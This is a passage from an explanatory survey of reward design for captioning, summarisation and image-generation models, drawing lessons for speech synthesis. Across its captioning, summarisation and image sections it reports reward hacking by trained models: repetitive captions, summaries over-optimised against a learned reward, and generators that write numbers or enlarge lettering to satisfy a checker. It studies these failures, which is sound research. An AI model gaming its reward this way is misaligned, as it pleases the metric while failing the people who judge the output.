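Captioning shows that the choice of metric can matter more than a likelihood term. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on likelihood, then switched entirely to a policy gradient. To score each word, their method completed the caption several times from that point and averaged the scores. This gives each word its own credit but roughly doubles training time. Speech would take longer still, because a synthesiser would have to turn every completion into sound before it could be scored.

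They trained networks on five rewards. Two were single overlap metrics, BLEU and CIDEr. The third combined BLEU, CIDEr and ROUGE with METEOR, which also measures overlap with human captions. The fourth, SPICE, breaks a caption down into objects, their attributes and their relations, and checks these against the human captions. The fifth, SPIDEr, gave equal weight to SPICE and CIDEr.

SPICE agreed better with human ratings than the older metrics did, but models trained with it as the reward produced detailed, repetitive captions, with phrases such as "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". SPICE largely ignores grammar, so repetition barely lowers the score. Adding CIDEr, which compares the wording, to the reward made the captions fluent again.

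The human evaluation compared captions from three networks, trained on likelihood, on the mixture of four metrics and on SPIDEr. Three raters judged each caption for 492 images, and the majority decided whether it was "bad", "okay", "good" or "excellent". After likelihood training, 38% of captions were at least "okay". Both combined rewards did significantly better. SPIDEr beat the mixture by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014), although the mixture had produced higher scores on all four of its own metrics, including a CIDEr score of 1.013 against 1.000 for SPIDEr.

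Liu and colleagues conclude that a useful metric must give good captions high scores and give high scores only to good captions. SPICE met only the first condition. As with speech metrics, correlations measured on existing outputs mainly test that condition.

These captions also had much more room to improve than Google's translations, and training on an imperfect metric can still improve a weak system. Raters accepted 87% of human captions, more than twice the share they accepted from the likelihood-trained network.

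### A reward learned from readers' choices

A reward model trained on people's choices can replace word matching altogether. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had hired labellers compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and released 64,832 comparisons. For a post x, a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the reward model r learned by minimising

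−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

which falls as the preferred summary's score rises above the other's. They then used PPO to train a summariser on

R = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

The second term is a KL penalty for moving away from the likelihood-trained network, π_start.

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with reinforcement learning to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a likelihood-trained network ten times as large, the figure was 43%. Part of the policy's advantage came from having learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference rates by about 5 percentage points, but labellers still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time.

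To compare rewards, Stiennon and colleagues didn't train a policy on ROUGE. They used best-of-n selection instead, with up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the same likelihood-trained network. When ROUGE made the selection, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned rewards. Best-of-n selection changes the policy by a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is only 6.6 for n = 2,048, so ROUGE became a poor guide after a fairly small move. The result probably applies to reinforcement learning too. For the learned rewards, summaries chosen by best-of-n and summaries from PPO had similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from its starting point.

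ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. Its rankings matched labellers' choices on 57% of pairs from likelihood-trained networks, but on only about 50% of pairs from the policy trained on human choices, no better than guessing. The reward models' rankings still matched labellers' choices on 62% of the policy's pairs. The comparison favours the learned reward, because hired labellers supplied both its training data and the final judgements. However, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so the labellers' preferences were not unusual.

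The learned reward was also flawed. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. In a separate experiment with an earlier reward model and a weak KL penalty, PPO raised the score so far that the reward model's predictions correlated negatively with people's choices. Summaries improved under light training but got worse under heavy training, as the over-optimisation curves predict.

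### Image generators

Diffusion models create a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat every step as a choice by the policy. The network predicts the mean of the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise around it, so each step has a known probability. The policy gradient is

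E[ r(x₀, c) Σ_t ∇ln p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

where c is the text prompt, x_t is the picture at step t and x₀ is the finished picture. One reward covers all 50 steps. They call the method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

One of their rewards came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, the closest equivalent of a MOS predictor. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images and needs no reference picture. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks, and training with this reward turned a generator of realistic animal photographs into one that made artistic drawings. Someone who asked for a photograph might not consider this an improvement, even if they found the drawings attractive.

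Flow-matching models take deterministic steps, so they need the added noise described earlier for speech. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied it to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used 10 steps per picture during training and 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast. Since both the policy and its frozen copy take Gaussian steps with the same spread, the KL penalty for a step is simply

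‖mean − reference mean‖² / (2σ²Δt)

They trained separate models on three rewards. One scored the number, colour and position of objects. Another used a text reader to check the lettering on signs and subtracted the character error rate from 1, with a minimum of zero. The third was PickScore, a network trained on people's choices between images. DeQA predicts image quality and ImageReward predicts people's preferences, and neither was a reward:

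| Reward | KL penalty | Rewarded score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

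With the penalty, the models gained almost as much reward and kept their image quality, but needed longer training. Liu and colleagues therefore dispute that a KL penalty is equivalent to stopping early, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for language models. The object scores support Liu and colleagues, since the two runs reached the same reward with very different image quality.

The PickScore run without a penalty produced pictures that converged on one style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. Neither quality score revealed this problem. People who rate one picture at a time would probably miss it too, because each picture can look good by itself.

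### Long training runs for images

When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, the generator eventually produced only noise. They also used a model that describes images to check whether a picture contained the right number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number on the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. They avoided these failures in their main examples by hand-picking the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that stopping early in this way prevents the collapse but does not address its cause.

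Similar failures appear in newer generators. *GDRO* (2026) found that training with Flow-GRPO on a lettering reward enlarged and straightened the text until the reward reached its maximum of 1, while detail and adherence to the rest of the prompt got worse. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows images from step 780 of a run in which unrequested people appeared and the style drifted towards animation. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), two reward models trained on the same human preferences led to different biases, although reward hacking began around step 1,020 with both. Better preference data alone may not remove such biases, since they also depend on the network that learns from the data.

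*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) reports no sign of reward hacking in its images, even after long training. But its repetition of Flow-GRPO with a text-rendering reward scored 3.46 on DeQA, well below the 4.07 that Liu and colleagues measured for the starting model.

Most of this evidence consists of automatic scores and researchers' own inspection of pictures, so it is weaker than the ratings of summaries and captions. Some 2026 work does include human judges. *Semantic-First* (2026) rewards emotion and content separately and reports a human evaluation alongside the automatic scores. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) has each set of pictures judged separately for text accuracy and visual quality, which could expose a model that makes text more legible by making the picture worse. However, the annotator was one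 of the paper's authors, and outside raters would give more convincing evidence.

### Lessons for speech

When training on a metric improved human ratings, another part of the training usually penalised faults that the metric did not measure. The likelihood term did this for Paulus's summaries and CIDEr did it for captions, while the KL penalty kept Stiennon's policy close to summaries that its reward model could score reliably. Adding a likelihood term to the loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for better ratings, since the captioning network improved without one and Google's translations did not improve with one.

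Speech synthesis could use the likelihood term directly. A synthesiser can keep learning to predict the audio tokens of human recordings while it receives a reward based on a recogniser's transcripts of its speech. Those recordings contain the varied intonation that the Korean call-centre voice lost. Noise removers usually combine a reward with squared error, which keeps the output close to the clean recording. But, as the perception-distortion trade-off implies, squared error doesn't make speech natural in the way that likelihood makes text fluent.

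Enlarging the lettering is much like slowing down synthesised speech for a recogniser. In both cases the policy makes its output easier for a machine to read, and the reward has no penalty for making it worse for people. Limits on duration address this in speech, and a limit on lettering size might do the same for pictures.

The listening test of Meta's speech reward model suggests that rewards learned from human choices also carry over to speech, but they take a lot of data. The Korean experiment used 600 preference pairs, about a hundredth of the number that Stiennon and colleagues released. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models gained only about 1.1 percentage points in accuracy each time the data doubled, so collecting somewhat more pairs may not help much. The drop in ROUGE's agreement with labellers suggests that it is also worth measuring a speech metric's agreement with listeners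 again on the trained system's output.

BLEU's difficulty with paraphrases depends more on the task. A sentence has many good translations, and BLEU penalises those that differ from the reference. A recording usually has only one correct transcript, so a lower WER is an improvement for a recogniser. Speech synthesis is closer to translation because a sentence can be read aloud well in many ways, but WER doesn't penalise a good reading for differing from a reference recording.
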